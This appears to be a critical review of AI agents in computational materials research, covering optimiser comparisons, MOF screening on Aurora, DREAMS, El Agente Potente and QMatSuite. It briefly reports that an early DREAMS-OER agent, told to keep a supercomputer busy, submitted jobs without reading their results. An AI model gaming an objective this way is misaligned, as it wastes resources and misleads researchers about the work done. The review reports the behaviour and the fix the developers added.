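Wang's group found that good published results often depended on one laboratory's equipment, modifications and working habits. Correa, Silva and colleagues (2026) studied this more systematically in *Are we facing a reproducibility crises in materials synthesis?*. They screened about 1,300 papers on each of two popular methods, one of which is growing molybdenum disulfide, a two-dimensional semiconductor, by chemical vapour deposition.

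For that material, 173 papers contained terms related to reproducibility or statistical analysis, but only one comprehensively tested whether the growth process itself was reproducible. Most of the others discussed the performance of finished devices. Similarly, for a standard method of making gold nanoparticles, only 20 of the 114 papers with such terms dealt with the synthesis. Papers on both methods often left out critical settings. Sharma's audit of DFT studies showed the same problem in computational papers.

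If the paper omits the tube's diameter, an agent can't convert the flow rate for another furnace. It may assume a typical value, and the resulting recipe will look as well founded as any other. A simple precaution is to have the agent mark each number as reported, converted or guessed.

Correa and colleagues leave open whether these methods are inherently erratic or just poorly described. Fuller reporting would help both agents and people if the descriptions are the problem. But if the methods are erratic, reading more papers will not produce a reliable recipe, and the laboratory has to repeat its own experiments to measure the variation.

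Published conditions are also biased towards successes, because papers seldom report failed experiments or the adjustments that followed them. If several papers report growing a crystal at 700 to 800 °C, a reader can't tell whether 650 °C failed or nobody tried it, so the edges of that range may have no physical meaning. A language model can add to the bias by staying too close to its source material, as the models in SimulCost did with worked examples. It therefore makes sense to treat a range from the literature as provisional, put a few early trials outside it, and widen it if the best result lies at an edge.

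Despite these faults, the literature is more useful than no knowledge. Staley, Arbaugh and colleagues (2026), in *Coupling Language Models with Physics-based Simulation for Synthesis of Inorganic Materials*, compared simulated routes for making niobium oxides. Language models proposed more viable routes than classical path-planning algorithms. But the classical algorithms had no chemical information beyond the simulation, and the team describes them as a foil rather than a direct competitor.

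### Autoresearch against classical optimisers

Existing knowledge can supply a range to search or a safer ingredient. A stronger claim is that an agent free to change the search space will find better answers than an optimiser confined to a fixed one. Testing this requires giving both the same budget and judging them by the same score. Such tests are easiest in machine learning, where a trial can take minutes.

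The usual test is autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs the training for a few minutes, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats. The agent can adjust a number, such as how fast the model learns, or rewrite part of the method. Optimisers normally adjust only a given list of numbers and options, called hyperparameters.

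*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared autoresearch with classical optimisers. The team extracted 14 settings from Karpathy's training code and set a range for each. Every method had 24 hours of training on one graphics processor, enough for about 300 five-minute trials, and the team repeated each search three times. The score, which started at about 0.991, measures how badly the trained model predicts text, so lower is better.

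| Method | What it could change | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur (hybrid) with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |
| Centaur (hybrid) with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9763 |
| TPE, a classical optimiser | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Any of the training code | 0.9770 |
| CMA-ES, a classical optimiser | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | Any of the training code | 0.9814 |
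| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |

TPE is a form of Bayesian optimisation that compares the settings of good and bad trials. CMA-ES keeps a running estimate of the most promising region and the directions in which to spread new trials.

Within the fixed list, the language model did worse than random search because it settled early on a narrow region. Two methods that used the same model in more elaborate ways also did worse than the classical optimisers. They kept proposing settings that needed too much memory, which crashed 48% and 61% of their trials, compared with 56% for random search and 11% for TPE. The model apparently learned little from the crashes.

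Letting the Qwen agent edit the code raised its improvement on the starting score from 0.0006 to 0.0096. But TPE achieved 0.0142 using only the listed settings, so these offered at least as much improvement as anything the agent found by rewriting code. With the more capable Claude Opus 4.6, the agent came within 0.0002 of TPE. Ferreira and colleagues write that it still fell short, but repeated runs typically varied by about ten times that difference, so a tie is a fairer description. Newer models may well do better.

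The hybrid, Centaur, ranked first. CMA-ES proposes every trial, but in 30% of them a language model receives the optimiser's current estimates and may replace the proposal, which it nearly always does. CMA-ES then learns from all the results, including those from the language model's choices. Centaur's lead over TPE is too small to mean much with Qwen and more convincing with Claude, at 0.0029, though the Claude result is based on three runs.

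### What 10,000 experiments show about new ideas

Li (2026) argues in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* that agents do more than tune hyperparameters. Two agents, one using Claude Opus and the other Gemini 2.5 Pro, designed 10,469 experiments over 27 days to detect collisions in dashcam video. Each design combined a pretrained model that turns frames into numbers, a network that processes those numbers in sequence, and a set of training options.

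In the experiments analysed after the last major bug fix, Li found that the choice of model and network accounted for 94% of the variation in scores, and the remaining settings for 6%. Li concludes that the agents were genuinely searching for better designs.

However, the 94% measures how much the design matters, and is little evidence of how well the agents chose it. Scores would also vary mostly with the design if the designs were picked at random. The figure also depends on some combinations having far more experiments than others. It falls to 50% with ten experiments from each combination.

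Most of the agents' choices also came from a list. The space that Li describes has six pretrained models, five networks and a few options for everything else, or 108,000 combinations before counting the continuous settings. A classical optimiser can search such a list, but the one in Li's comparison could pick only from experiments that the agents had already designed. The one independent comparison was with random choice from the full list. After 50 trials, the best random design had scored 0.965 and the agents' best 0.985. (These scores are higher than the 0.9245 that Li gives for the winning design, so they presumably come from a different evaluation.)

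The 100 best designs all used V-JEPA 2, a model pretrained on video. The agents spent the first ten days on models made for still images. If V-JEPA 2 was among the options from the start, choosing at random would have led to it after about six experiments.

The agents had one idea from outside the initial search space, which was to combine the outputs of three pretrained models. They generated over 50 variants, and the best ranked tenth overall, a respectable result for a new idea.

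The largest score increases came from fixing bugs. One bug caused 8,730 experiments to run on contaminated test data, and others made the program ignore settings the agents had chosen. None of the bugs produced an error message, and the agents kept proposing designs until people found the bugs. An agent gains little from searching an enormous space if the software doesn't run the experiments the agent specified.

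### Letting an optimiser search the agent's ideas

In both of these studies, the agent that proposed changes also decided what to try next. *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (Sergazinov, Chistyakov and colleagues, 2026) separated the two jobs for prediction from tables of data, such as customer records or sensor readings.

They first ran ordinary autoresearch for 50 steps on each of four datasets. On average, it finished 0.1% behind a classical optimiser given the same number of trials. The agent's calls cost 20 to 50 dollars per dataset.

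The team then split each prediction model's code into parts, such as data preparation, network structure and training method, and asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 to write alternatives for each part. The agent did this once per model, without seeing any of the datasets, and cost 10 dollars per model. A classical optimiser treated the choice of alternative for each part as another setting and searched these choices together with the usual numerical settings. On the same four datasets, searching this larger space beat the optimiser's results in the original space by 1.3%.

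The average gain over 45 datasets was 0.6%, and it was 2.0% for predicting numerical values on small and medium datasets. The main exception was RealMLP, a model whose designers had already tuned its default settings across many datasets. The larger space hardly changed RealMLP's numerical predictions and made its classification 0.8% worse on medium and large datasets. Widening the space can therefore make results worse when experts have already chosen it well, because the optimiser uses part of its search budget on worse options.

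Sergazinov and colleagues found that the winning combinations on 18 datasets were all different. This helps explain why autoresearch did poorly. It tests one edit at a time and discards any that doesn't help immediately, so it can miss two changes that help only when made together. Varying one DFT setting at a time has the same weakness.

### What carries over to materials

The same division of labour should work here. An agent could suggest extra elements for an alloy, other ways to cut a surface, or other starting arrangements of magnetic moments. Ordinary software would check each suggestion and add the valid ones to the list of options, which an optimiser would then search. Gupta and colleagues' hybrid for gene experiments also supports splitting the work this way.

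The ranking of agents and optimisers is less likely to carry over to materials research, because many materials searches run far fewer trials, stopping after 20 or 30. If each trial were a three-hour DFT calculation, 300 trials would take one machine more than five weeks. An optimiser has fewer results to learn from in a short search, and so less chance to overtake a method that starts with some knowledge. The machine-learning studies may therefore underestimate what an agent can contribute to such a search.

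Materials researchers also have to be more careful about what an agent may change. In autoresearch, any edit that runs is a legitimate candidate, because a fixed test on unseen text scores the result. In a materials calculation, an edit can change the measurement itself. An agent asked for a surface that binds carbon monoxide strongly could appear to find one by switching from PBE to LDA, which shifts the calculated energies without changing the material. The agent should be free to add candidates, but any change of method should apply to all of them and be checked against experiment.

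A new material also has to be possible to make, a requirement with no equivalent in machine learning. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* asks language models to find new electrical insulators that conduct heat well, for use in stacked computer chips. The seven models tested each found between 1.3 and 4.0 new materials per run, according to calculations. Only one of these materials, from GPT-5.6 Sol, had a plausible synthesis route. The company is trying to make the materials in its laboratory.

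### Twenty-eight metals and a scandium compound

*Hierarchical Multi-agent Large Language Model Reasoning for Autonomous Functional Materials Discovery* (Rothfarb, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest savings claimed for an agent in materials simulation. The team's system, MASTER, looks for a metal atom that binds carbon monoxide with a given strength. In the main test, the atom sits on a copper surface. The GPT-5 agents choose a metal, see its binding energy and choose again until the energy falls in the target range. The team reports that this reasoning cut the number of simulations by up to 90% compared with trial and error.

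The candidates were a fixed list of 28 metals, three to five of which met each target. By the formula used earlier, random choice should find the first one after about 5 to 7 trials on average. For weak binding, a single agent using the most reasoning took 2.6 trials, an acceleration factor of 2 or 3. The 90% figure seems to come from comparing how many trials each method needed before nearly every search had succeeded. An unlucky random search can take 24 to 26 trials, so this comparison makes random choice look much worse than its average.

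The study compared the agents only with forms of random choice, not with Bayesian optimisation or a simple rule such as moving along a row of the periodic table until the binding is weak enough. Carbon monoxide on metals is also a textbook subject, so the agents began with a good idea of the answer. With the most reasoning, the single agent correctly picked gold on its first try in about a third of its searches for weak binding.

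As a control, Rothfarb and colleagues told a "rogue" agent to choose at random and ignore all chemistry. It still favoured heavy metals such as iridium and osmium. These metals happen to bind carbon monoxide strongly, so the agent beat every other version of the system on the strong-binding target. On the weak-binding target, it did worse than true random choice. If a language model listed the candidates for a search space, the list could have the same kind of bias, and a researcher would not notice it from the results for a single target.

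The University of Michigan's *DREAMS-OER* has more freedom than MASTER's agents, which could not add a metal to the list. It extends the university's DREAMS from single studies to screening campaigns. It searches GNoME, a Google DeepMind database of about 381,000 predicted materials, for catalysts that help release oxygen when electricity splits water. Production screening is still under way, and the results so far come from development runs.

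In one of these runs, the agent began with papers that pointed to iridium and ruthenium. An early test gave an exceptional result for a compound of yttrium and iridium, but the database contained few similar compounds. Scandium sits directly above yttrium in the periodic table and often behaves like it, so the agent proposed replacing yttrium with scandium. It recorded this hypothesis and tested the scandium compound, which did not perform as hoped. The agent then noted that the search needed a new direction.

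This is sensible scientific behaviour, and the rejection is at least as valuable as the proposal. This agent changed course because of what it had calculated, whereas Gupta and colleagues' older agents did equally well with shuffled results. But swapping an element for its neighbour in the same column is a standard rule that a script can apply to a whole database. Sheng and colleagues built their own model of the rubidium compound in much the same way, from a known structure containing caesium and antimony. If the scandium compound was already in GNoME, a full screening would also have reached it eventually.

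The development runs also show that a campaign can easily drift from its goal. When the developers told an early version of the agent to keep the supercomputer busy, it learned to submit jobs without reading the results. The agent now has to record a conclusion and a next step for every finished calculation before it can wait for others to finish. Many calculations also fail. In the runs described, 20 of the 56 jobs that placed an oxygen atom on a surface produced no usable result. All the follow-up jobs for the candidate with the best oxygen result then failed, so the agent couldn't tell whether that candidate was a good catalyst.

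The agent tested only 30 candidates in these runs, and the University of Michigan team reports no comparison with random choice or an optimiser. The production campaign could provide better evidence if the team counts how many of the agent's proposals were not in the database and how many of those beat the best material already in it.

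## Running thousands of calculations

DREAMS-OER tested only 30 candidates in its development runs, whereas a full screening campaign covers thousands. Agents tend to work one step at a time, which becomes a problem at that scale. Developers have solved this by using ordinary workflow software to run the jobs, which also leaves the agent with less to do.

### Why one call at a time wastes a supercomputer

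An agent that thinks, acts and observes in turn may run simulations one at a time, waiting for each result before starting the next. This wastes little capacity on a laptop but leaves nearly all of a supercomputer idle.

*Multi-Agent Orchestration for High-Throughput Materials Screening on a Leadership-Class System* (Pham, Tummalapalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a screening on Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory. Each of Aurora's nodes (separate computers) has six graphics processors with two tiles each, and each tile can run one simulation, so 256 nodes can run 3,072 simulations at once. The largest production run needed 4,608 simulations of roughly 50 minutes each, which took around two hours on 256 nodes and would have taken about 160 days one after another.

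Submitting each job without waiting for it to finish removes most of the delay, but each submission still requires a call to the language model. At ten seconds per call, submitting 4,608 simulations would take almost 13 hours, so a single call has to launch a whole batch.

Agents that manage their own jobs also burden a cluster's scheduler, the software that allocates its computing resources. Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, analysed logs from a Harvard cluster that serves many fields. Over less than four weeks in the summer of 2026, people who ran coding agents made up 19.5% of users but submitted 55.8% of jobs. About a third of the agents' jobs finished within a minute, compared with 9.3% of jobs submitted by humans. Agents cancelled 10.3% of their jobs, compared with 2.3% for humans, and queried the scheduler 1.7 times as often per job.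 Some of the gap may reflect which researchers adopt agents, but the pattern fits trial and error, in which an agent launches a job, sees a mistake, cancels and resubmits. This is a reasonable way to debug one calculation, but it works poorly for running ten thousand.

### Planner, executors and workflow manager

The Argonne system splits the work between several agents and a workflow manager called Parsl. A planner agent reads the request, divides it into independent tasks and passes these to executor agents, whose number grows with the amount of work. Each executor calls a simulation tool, which writes a job description and hands it to Parsl. Parsl then finds a free tile, starts the job and tracks it. The executor doesn't have to wait for the simulation to finish, so several executors can request batches at the same time. When the simulations finish, another agent gathers the results with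 prepared tools and ranks the materials.

Only Parsl handles individual simulations, so the language model's workload depends mainly on the number of task types. A request for one property of 5,000 materials needs little more planning than the same request for 50.

Ordinary software also uses this kind of hierarchy, to avoid overloading a central scheduler. In *Overcoming Orchestration Bottlenecks at Exascale*, Tummalapalli, Morozov and colleagues (2026) tested how many short tasks a workflow manager can hand out on Aurora. When every processor core reported directly to one scheduler, the scheduler became overloaded and the test failed beyond 256 nodes. Adding one layer of managers raised the limit to roughly a thousand nodes. With two layers, their own program, which contains no language model, ran up to eight million tasks on 8,192 nodes.

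They also found that when some tasks take much longer than others, starting the longest first shortens the whole run, because a long task that starts last leaves the rest of the machine idle. A fixed rule can set this order when task lengths are easy to predict.

### The Aurora screening

The Argonne team was looking for metal-organic frameworks (MOFs) that could harvest drinking water from air. MOFs are porous crystals made of metal atoms joined by organic molecules. A good one takes up a lot of water at 60% humidity and releases most of it at 10%. Its working capacity is the difference between the amounts of water it holds at those two humidities, so each framework needs two simulations, one at each humidity.

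The simulations use grand canonical Monte Carlo. The program repeatedly tries to insert, move or remove a water molecule at random, and accepts or rejects each change according to the energy and the surrounding water pressure. After enough cycles, the average number of molecules in the pores settles.

The team ran two sets of tests with very different simulation lengths:

| | Speed test | Production runs |
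|---|---|---|
| Frameworks | 5,591 | 9 per node, up to 2,304 |
| Simulations | 11,182 | 18 per node, up to 4,608 |
| Cycles per simulation | 50,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Nodes | 8 to 256 | 1 to 256 |

The speed test covered the whole database, but the team cut each simulation to a fortieth of its production length so that eight nodes could finish within the time limit. The test measures strong scaling, meaning how much faster a fixed amount of work gets done on more nodes. If T(N) is the time on N nodes, the efficiency relative to eight nodes is

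efficiency = 8 × T(8) / (N × T(N))

Pham and colleagues report that scaling is nearly perfect up to 32 nodes but that efficiency falls to 64.9% at the largest sizes, where 100% would be perfect scaling. At 64.9% efficiency, the screen would run about 21 times faster on 256 nodes than on eight, compared with 32 times faster under perfect scaling.

Much of the loss probably comes from the test being so short. The agents' overhead, which includes calls to the language model and coordination between agents, was 60 to 90 seconds per run. If simulation time is proportional to the number of cycles, the shortened simulations took around 75 seconds each. With 256 nodes there are fewer than four simulations per tile, so the computing would last only four or five minutes, and the overhead would add a lot to that. In the production runs, which took 5,500 to 8,000 seconds, the same overhead is only 1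 or 2%.

The production runs also wasted capacity in a less obvious way, because eighteen simulations don't divide evenly among a node's twelve tiles. If all took equally long, half the tiles would be idle in the second round, wasting a quarter of the node's capacity over the two rounds. Actual times ranged from 1,600 to 4,400 seconds, depending on the size of the crystal and how much water it held, so the real figure will differ. Adjusting the batch size would have no downside, and either an agent or a script could do it.

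Only the production runs provide evidence about which materials are good. Most of the 2,304 frameworks had a working capacity below 1 mole of water per kilogram, and the best reached 7.06 moles, or about 127 grams, per kilogram. These frameworks are 41% of the database, so the "top 20%" that the agent reported is the top fifth of this sample, not of the full database. At the same speed, the full database would have taken roughly four to five hours on 256 nodes. The team presents the results as a test of the software and does not claim to have found the best material.

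Of the 25 runs in the two sets of tests, 21 completed. The other four stopped because the open-weight language model, gpt-oss-120b, passed invalid arguments to a tool. The team restarted them from the original request. A newer model would probably make this mistake less often. Returning the error to the model for correction, as LatticeMind does with faulty input files, might also have let some of the runs finish.

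Researchers had specified almost all of this screen in the prompt: the database, the temperature, both humidities, the number of cycles and the ranking rule. The agent simulated every framework it was given under both conditions, which is an exhaustive grid search. A short Parsl script with two loops would have launched the same 4,608 simulations, so the agent saved no computing. It helped by letting a researcher start the screen in plain English without knowing Parsl or Aurora. This is useful, though the team did not measure how much time it saves.

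The benefit is clearer in another test, where the team asked for three screenings at once, of water, carbon dioxide and nitrogen, each under its own conditions. The planner gave one to each of three executors, and nobody had to change the code. The simulations were shortened to 50,000 cycles, so the test is evidence that the agent interpreted the request correctly, but not that its rankings were right.

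### Fixed graphs and free code in El Agente Potente

The Argonne planner plans its tasks from scratch for each request. *El Agente Potente* (Ko, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Toronto system that fixes more of the procedure in advance. The system runs simulations with machine-learned potentials. For standard work, it follows a prepared network of steps called an execution graph. In this graph, ordinary code relaxes each structure, optionally discards unstable ones, calculates properties and collects the results. The language model turns the request into a form with defined fields, and a second, smaller model decides which properties to calculate for each relaxed structure.

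If the calculation for one structure fails, the graph records the failure and continues with the other structures. For work the graph doesn't cover, a coding agent writes a Python script that can call the same tested functions.

Ko and colleagues tested whether using the agent changes the results. They calculated the stiffness and heat capacity of 500 crystals five times with the graph and five times with a handwritten script. The averages were almost identical, and the variation between repeats was similarly small. One crystal occasionally failed with both methods. This agreement is what one would hope for, since both methods used the same potential and settings, and it means a group can adopt the graph without losing reproducibility.

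The test also shows that a uniform campaign has little need for an agent. Every crystal needed the same properties calculated, so a script could have made that decision once, but the graph as described calls the smaller model separately for each crystal. Separate decisions are useful only when structures need different treatment, for example if some are metals and others insulators.

The coding mode did well on a different job, comparing three potentials on 1,000 crystals. All 3,000 calculations finished. The agent wrote only the loop, which called existing functions to run the physics calculations.

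The team then compared the graph with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, equipped with a library of written instructions for atomistic simulations. Both had to simulate how much carbon dioxide a well-known MOF called HKUST-1 takes up, five times each:

| | El Agente Potente | Claude Code with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Time per run | about 6 minutes | 16 to 19 minutes |
| Tool calls | 1 | 17 to 30 |
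| Tokens | about 27,000 | 656,000 to 1.25 million |
| Average language-model cost | $0.152 | $0.638 |
| Uptake (millimoles per gram) | 1.72 to 2.08 | 0.54 to 2.16 |

Claude Code worked out the procedure again in every run, which explains most of the extra tokens. Its choices also varied: it relaxed the framework first in one run, considered and rejected this step in another, and did not mention it in the other three. Repeating that reasoning each time makes little sense for a calculation that a group will run hundreds of times.

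The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the two designs, because the systems used different language models and different potentials. The uptakes also show that a campaign's results can be consistent but inaccurate. Experiments give about 4.1 to 4.2 millimoles per gram, more than twice the average of either system. The simulations were short, and Ko and colleagues describe the values as suitable only for screening.

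A potential can even get the sign of an energy change wrong. For one reaction on an iron surface, DFT gives +0.85 electronvolts. In El Agente Potente, one potential gave +0.53 and another gave −2.28, with the same starting structures and procedure. A graph that used the second potential would repeat its error across thousands of surfaces.

### From 400,000 papers to eleven candidates

DREAMS (MOF screening) covers more stages of the work. In *An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to look for MOFs that can capture carbon dioxide from the damp exhaust of a power station. A coordinating agent passes work between four modules, which handle literature, crystal structures, properties and screening. Established software produces all the numbers.

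The literature module retrieved more than 400,000 papers and linked them to entries in the Cambridge Structural Database, a collection of measured crystal structures. The structure module removed leftover solvent from the crystals, which gave over 190,000 candidates. It then ran a series of programs that look for errors such as missing atoms, and kept only structures that passed every program applied. The screening used increasingly expensive methods on what remained:

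| Stage | What it tests | Structures left | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure checks | Errors in the crystal structure | 64,071 | about 66% |
| Simple rules | Pore width, precious metals, exposed metal atoms | 6,999 | 89% |
| Single-molecule insertion | Attraction to water, carbon dioxide and nitrogen | 638 | 91% |
| Full adsorption simulation | Capacity and selectivity for carbon dioxide | 11 | 98% |

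The insertion stage places one test molecule at many random positions in the empty framework and averages the results. This quickly shows how strongly the framework attracts each gas when very little of the gas is present. The last stage simulates a mixture of carbon dioxide and nitrogen at two pressures, using the same Monte Carlo method as the Aurora screening.

Filtering candidates in stages saves a lot of computing. Only 638 structures reached the full simulation, about 1% of the 64,071 that an exhaustive screen would have covered. The saving comes from the order of the filters, and a script could apply them in the same order. The agent proposed that order, the simulation conditions and the logic for selecting candidates. A researcher set the criteria for the first filter and reviewed the plans before they were carried out.

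A filter can also reject good materials. CALF-20, a MOF already in commercial use for carbon capture, failed the insertion stage because it attracts water too strongly, and the team kept it only as a benchmark. Nobody knows how many other useful materials failed, but sending a small random sample of rejected structures to the next stage would give an estimate.

The later checks were all simulations. In a model of an industrial capture process, ten of the eleven candidates produced purer carbon dioxide than CALF-20. The ten candidates tested in fully saturated air kept over 93% of their dry uptake, while CALF-20 lost nearly all of its uptake. Molecular dynamics then gave reason to doubt one candidate, SOYZOY, because its pore openings never became wide enough for carbon dioxide to pass during simulations lasting 25 trillionths of a second. The Monte Carlo program had not revealed this problem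 because it inserts molecules directly into the pores.

Nobody has yet tested the eleven candidates as capture materials in a laboratory. Chen and colleagues also note that the adsorption simulations held the frameworks rigid and that their heat capacities are probably too low.

The team emphasizes that the best candidates came from unrelated research. One had appeared in a study of luminescence and another in a study of magnetism, so a search of the carbon-capture literature would have missed both. A conventional screen of the same crystal structures would have found the same materials, because the team's screening did not exclude structures without a linked paper. Of nine candidates whose origins the team lists, five were already in CoRE MOF 2024, an existing database built for such screens. The literature module is more useful after screening, when a chemist wants to know how to make the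 material.

### Catching faults in a batch

In a campaign of this size, a faulty checking program can let through hundreds of bad structures without an error message. The modules of DREAMS (MOF screening) therefore predict the share of structures that should pass each step, compare the prediction with the outcome, and investigate any unexpected result.

The team tested this by planting faults in nine batches of 200 files and mixing them with fifteen untouched batches. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on faulty and untouched batches, was 0.92 for DREAMS (MOF screening) and 0.82 for an agent with the same tools but no required check after each step. If the whole difference came from the faulty batches, it amounts to about two of the nine. A language model that saw the same statistics but couldn't rerun anything missed almost every fault, and fixed rules triggered reruns of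 many batches with no faults.

These are useful results for a small test, but every planted fault pushed at least one count outside its normal range, and every method received those ranges. A fault that kept the counts within their normal ranges would be much harder to find.

### When a script is enough

Whether a campaign needs an agent depends more on how many different decisions it requires while it runs than on how many calculations it includes.

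The Alexandria materials database shows how far uniform computing can go without an AI agent. In *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026) describe about 15 million DFT calculations that their group built up over a decade. They also calculated what happens when any two of 193,416 stable compounds meet, solving the same small problem for 18.7 billion pairs. This took 15,533 core-hours, or about three thousandths of a second per pair on one processor core. A language model spending one second on each pair would have needed nearly 600 years.

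The group added an agent only afterwards, to answer questions using the finished data. When asked for a new solar-cell material, the agent made 45 tool calls in under five minutes. It rejected its first choice because the reaction that forms it releases so little energy that a disordered alloy would probably form instead. It then chose a compound of strontium, zinc and phosphorus. This is one example without a laboratory test, but it makes sense to use an agent for the questions and not the calculations, because each question needs its own combination of filters, while the calculations repeated the same steps many times.

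Agents also suit work that keeps changing. After finishing its first database, the DREAMS (MOF screening) team gave the system a single instruction to add material from the following six months. The system found the new papers, linked them to structures and added 3,919 files, while a researcher confirmed each plan. A group that runs one screen a year may prefer to write a script, but the script would need constant rewriting if the screen changed every week.

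An agent can also help with irregular failures that remain after fixed rules have corrected the regular ones. Vegh and colleagues cite a campaign of more than 12,000 molecular calculations in which automated correction cut the failure rate from 25.1% to 1.2%. That leaves about 150 failures, few enough for an agent to read every log. They also cite a much harder search for new metal complexes, where only 22% of 6,336 calculations gave a valid structure. An agent could read a sample of the roughly 4,900 failures, group them by cause and propose a rule for each group. Repairing them one at a time would be slow and could leave the results inconsistent.

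An agent can write the script for a large uniform campaign, much as the coding mode of El Agente Potente wrote the loop for its 3,000 calculations. The agent can also test the script on a few dozen materials and fix what breaks before the campaign starts. A workflow manager can then run the remaining calculations without calling a language model again.

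## Checking results and the judgement it takes

A workflow manager can run ten thousand calculations without calling a language model, but it will also repeat any mistake in its script ten thousand times. Crashed runs are easy to count, but silent errors are much harder to find because no run has failed and every input file may be valid. In the cases below, the software mostly did what the agent instructed. The mistakes were in how long the agent simulated, which settings it relied on, or how it interpreted the result.

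### A force field that passed its test

Zhang and Yakobson gave MatClaw two other tasks on the same ferroelectric material before its search over field and temperature. Each went badly the first time and better after a small change to the instructions.

One task was to train a machine-learned potential. To save computing time, the agent took its training data from an existing potential for the material instead of from DFT. It could stop when the average error in the forces fell below 0.10 electronvolts per ångström on test data not used for training. The agent chose the temperatures and the length of the simulations itself.

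The agent ran five simulations at 200 to 500 kelvin, each lasting 1 picosecond (a trillionth of a second). The resulting potential had an error of 0.082, and the agent finished in 44 minutes. However, the material switches when its copper atoms cross from one side of the layer to the other, which takes 10 picoseconds or more. No copper atom crossed in any of the simulations. The test data came from an even shorter simulation, so they contained no crossings either. The potential had learned how copper atoms vibrate around their resting positions, but its low error was not evidence that it could model switching, which the researchers wanted to study.

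For the second attempt, Zhang and Yakobson gave the agent the paper that describes how the existing potential was trained, and told it to simulate for at least 20 picoseconds at each temperature. The agent learned from the paper to train several potentials and compare their predictions. It added an arrangement of atoms to the training data only if the predicted forces differed by between 0.05 and 0.15 electronvolts per ångström. A smaller difference means the training data already cover similar arrangements, so adding another helps little, and a larger one means the arrangement is probably unphysical. In one simulation at 1,000 kelvin, the agent kept 26 of 501 arrangements.

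Copper atoms now crossed often, and the error started at 0.103 because the test had become harder. Two more rounds of training brought it down to 0.098, which met the target, so the more useful potential has the worse score. Zhang and Yakobson don't report running both potentials on the second set of test data, which would have shown how much better the more useful one is. They also changed two things at once, and the 20-picosecond minimum alone would have put crossings into the data, so it's unclear how much the paper added.

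### A Curie temperature and its error bar

The other task was to find the Curie temperature, above which the copper atoms no longer favour one side of the layer. The agent simulated eleven temperatures and reported 230 ± 35 kelvin. But in its data, the measure of order rose from 0.101 ångström at 300 kelvin to 0.153 at 350, although order should decrease as the material heats up. The simulations had not sampled enough switching for the averages to settle, but the agent still fitted a Curie temperature to them.

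Zhang and Yakobson then added one requirement, that the agent run a trial simulation near the expected transition and confirm that the measure of order had settled. In the trial, the atoms' overall direction of displacement reversed 46 times in 30 picoseconds. The agent concluded that it should average the size of the displacement, regardless of direction, and run longer simulations at temperatures near the transition. It reported a transition temperature of 261 ± 10 kelvin, using 8 steps instead of 17.

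These two results are too close to clearly separate a failure from a success, because their ranges, 195 to 265 and 251 to 271 kelvin, overlap. Both attempts used 360 atoms and ran for 100 picoseconds near the transition. Each was run only once, so the second result's smaller uncertainty may be partly due to chance. That uncertainty, ± 10 kelvin, also leaves out any error from the small size of the model, which contains just 36 copper atoms. Repeating the work with a larger layer would show how much the size matters.

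Experiments on bulk crystals give about 315 kelvin, and a reader might take the missing 54 kelvin for the agent's error. To find the cause, the researchers had the agent repeat the calculation for a bulk crystal with the same potential. It got 343 ± 5 kelvin, in line with the value already published for that potential. So the potential puts the bulk transition about 28 kelvin too high, and going from a bulk crystal to a single layer lowers it by about 82:

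315 + 28 − 82 = 261

Most of the 82 kelvin difference probably arises because a single layer has no neighbouring layers to help keep its copper atoms in order, though the bulk model was also ten times larger. The agent did the bulk calculation competently once someone asked for it. According to the paper's acknowledgements, a colleague's comment prompted the discussion of the discrepancy.

### Notes that helped an agent and misled it

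QMatSuite, Huang's platform for running simulation programs, lets agents save notes for later sessions. Huang tested whether this helps with a difficult property of iron, the anomalous Hall conductivity, which measures how strongly a magnet's own magnetisation pushes an electric current sideways. The published value is about −751 siemens per centimetre. Claude Opus 4.6 did the same calculation three times, each time in a fresh session with the notes from earlier runs:

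| Run | Notes available | Result (siemens per centimetre) | Difference from published value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | −1,100 | 47% |
| Second | 6 | −846 | 13% |
| Third | 9 | −772 | 3% |

In the first run, the agent lost about three hours to a silent error. The calculation kept giving a conductivity of zero, which is impossible for ordinary magnetic iron. After 14 attempts, the agent found that one step of the DFT program treats the iron as non-magnetic unless that step's input repeats the starting magnetisation, even though the density it reads is already magnetic. The agent recorded this and avoided the problem in the next two runs. In the third run, it had a first usable result within an hour and then spent 19 hours testing convergence.

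One note from the third run was wrong about the frozen window, a range of energies in which a later step has to reproduce the electrons' states exactly. Electrons fill the states up to the Fermi energy, about 17.5 electronvolts here, and the top of the window should be well above that. The agent recommended 17 electronvolts because that setting had led to the best match with the published value.

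Huang later had the same model review the notes in a separate session. Using the agent's own data, it identified the result at 17 as an outlier, while limits of 18.5 and 20 both gave about −628. It also checked the official tutorial files, which contradicted the recommendation, then marked the note as wrong and wrote a corrected one. The reviewing session had an advantage because Huang had deliberately kept tutorials and web search away from the sessions that ran the calculations.

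The correction also weakens the headline result of −772, which appears to depend on the same faulty setting. Later agents found the value 17 in the record of the best run. The errors from the coarse window and from the finer sampling used at the end happened to cancel. With the window set properly, the tests settled about 16% from the published value, so the agent had learned less than the fall from 47% to 3% suggests.

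Agents then repeated the iron calculation in six more sessions, with the corrected notes available. In all six, they copied the value 17 from the best run's record despite the warning, and their results differed from the published value by 16 to 23%. Marking a recommendation as wrong evidently isn't enough to stop agents from using it if the number still appears in a result that looks successful.

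For nickel, the agent had no earlier result to copy. Without notes, it needed 14 runs, half of which failed, and came within about 5% of the published value. With 15 unreviewed notes from iron, it needed nine runs, three of which were wasted because it followed the bad advice. With 21 reviewed notes, it needed three runs, none of which failed, and Huang reports a difference of 1%. Published values for nickel range from about 2,000 to 2,400, so close agreement with one of them is weak evidence of accuracy. Huang accepts that errors may have cancelled here too.

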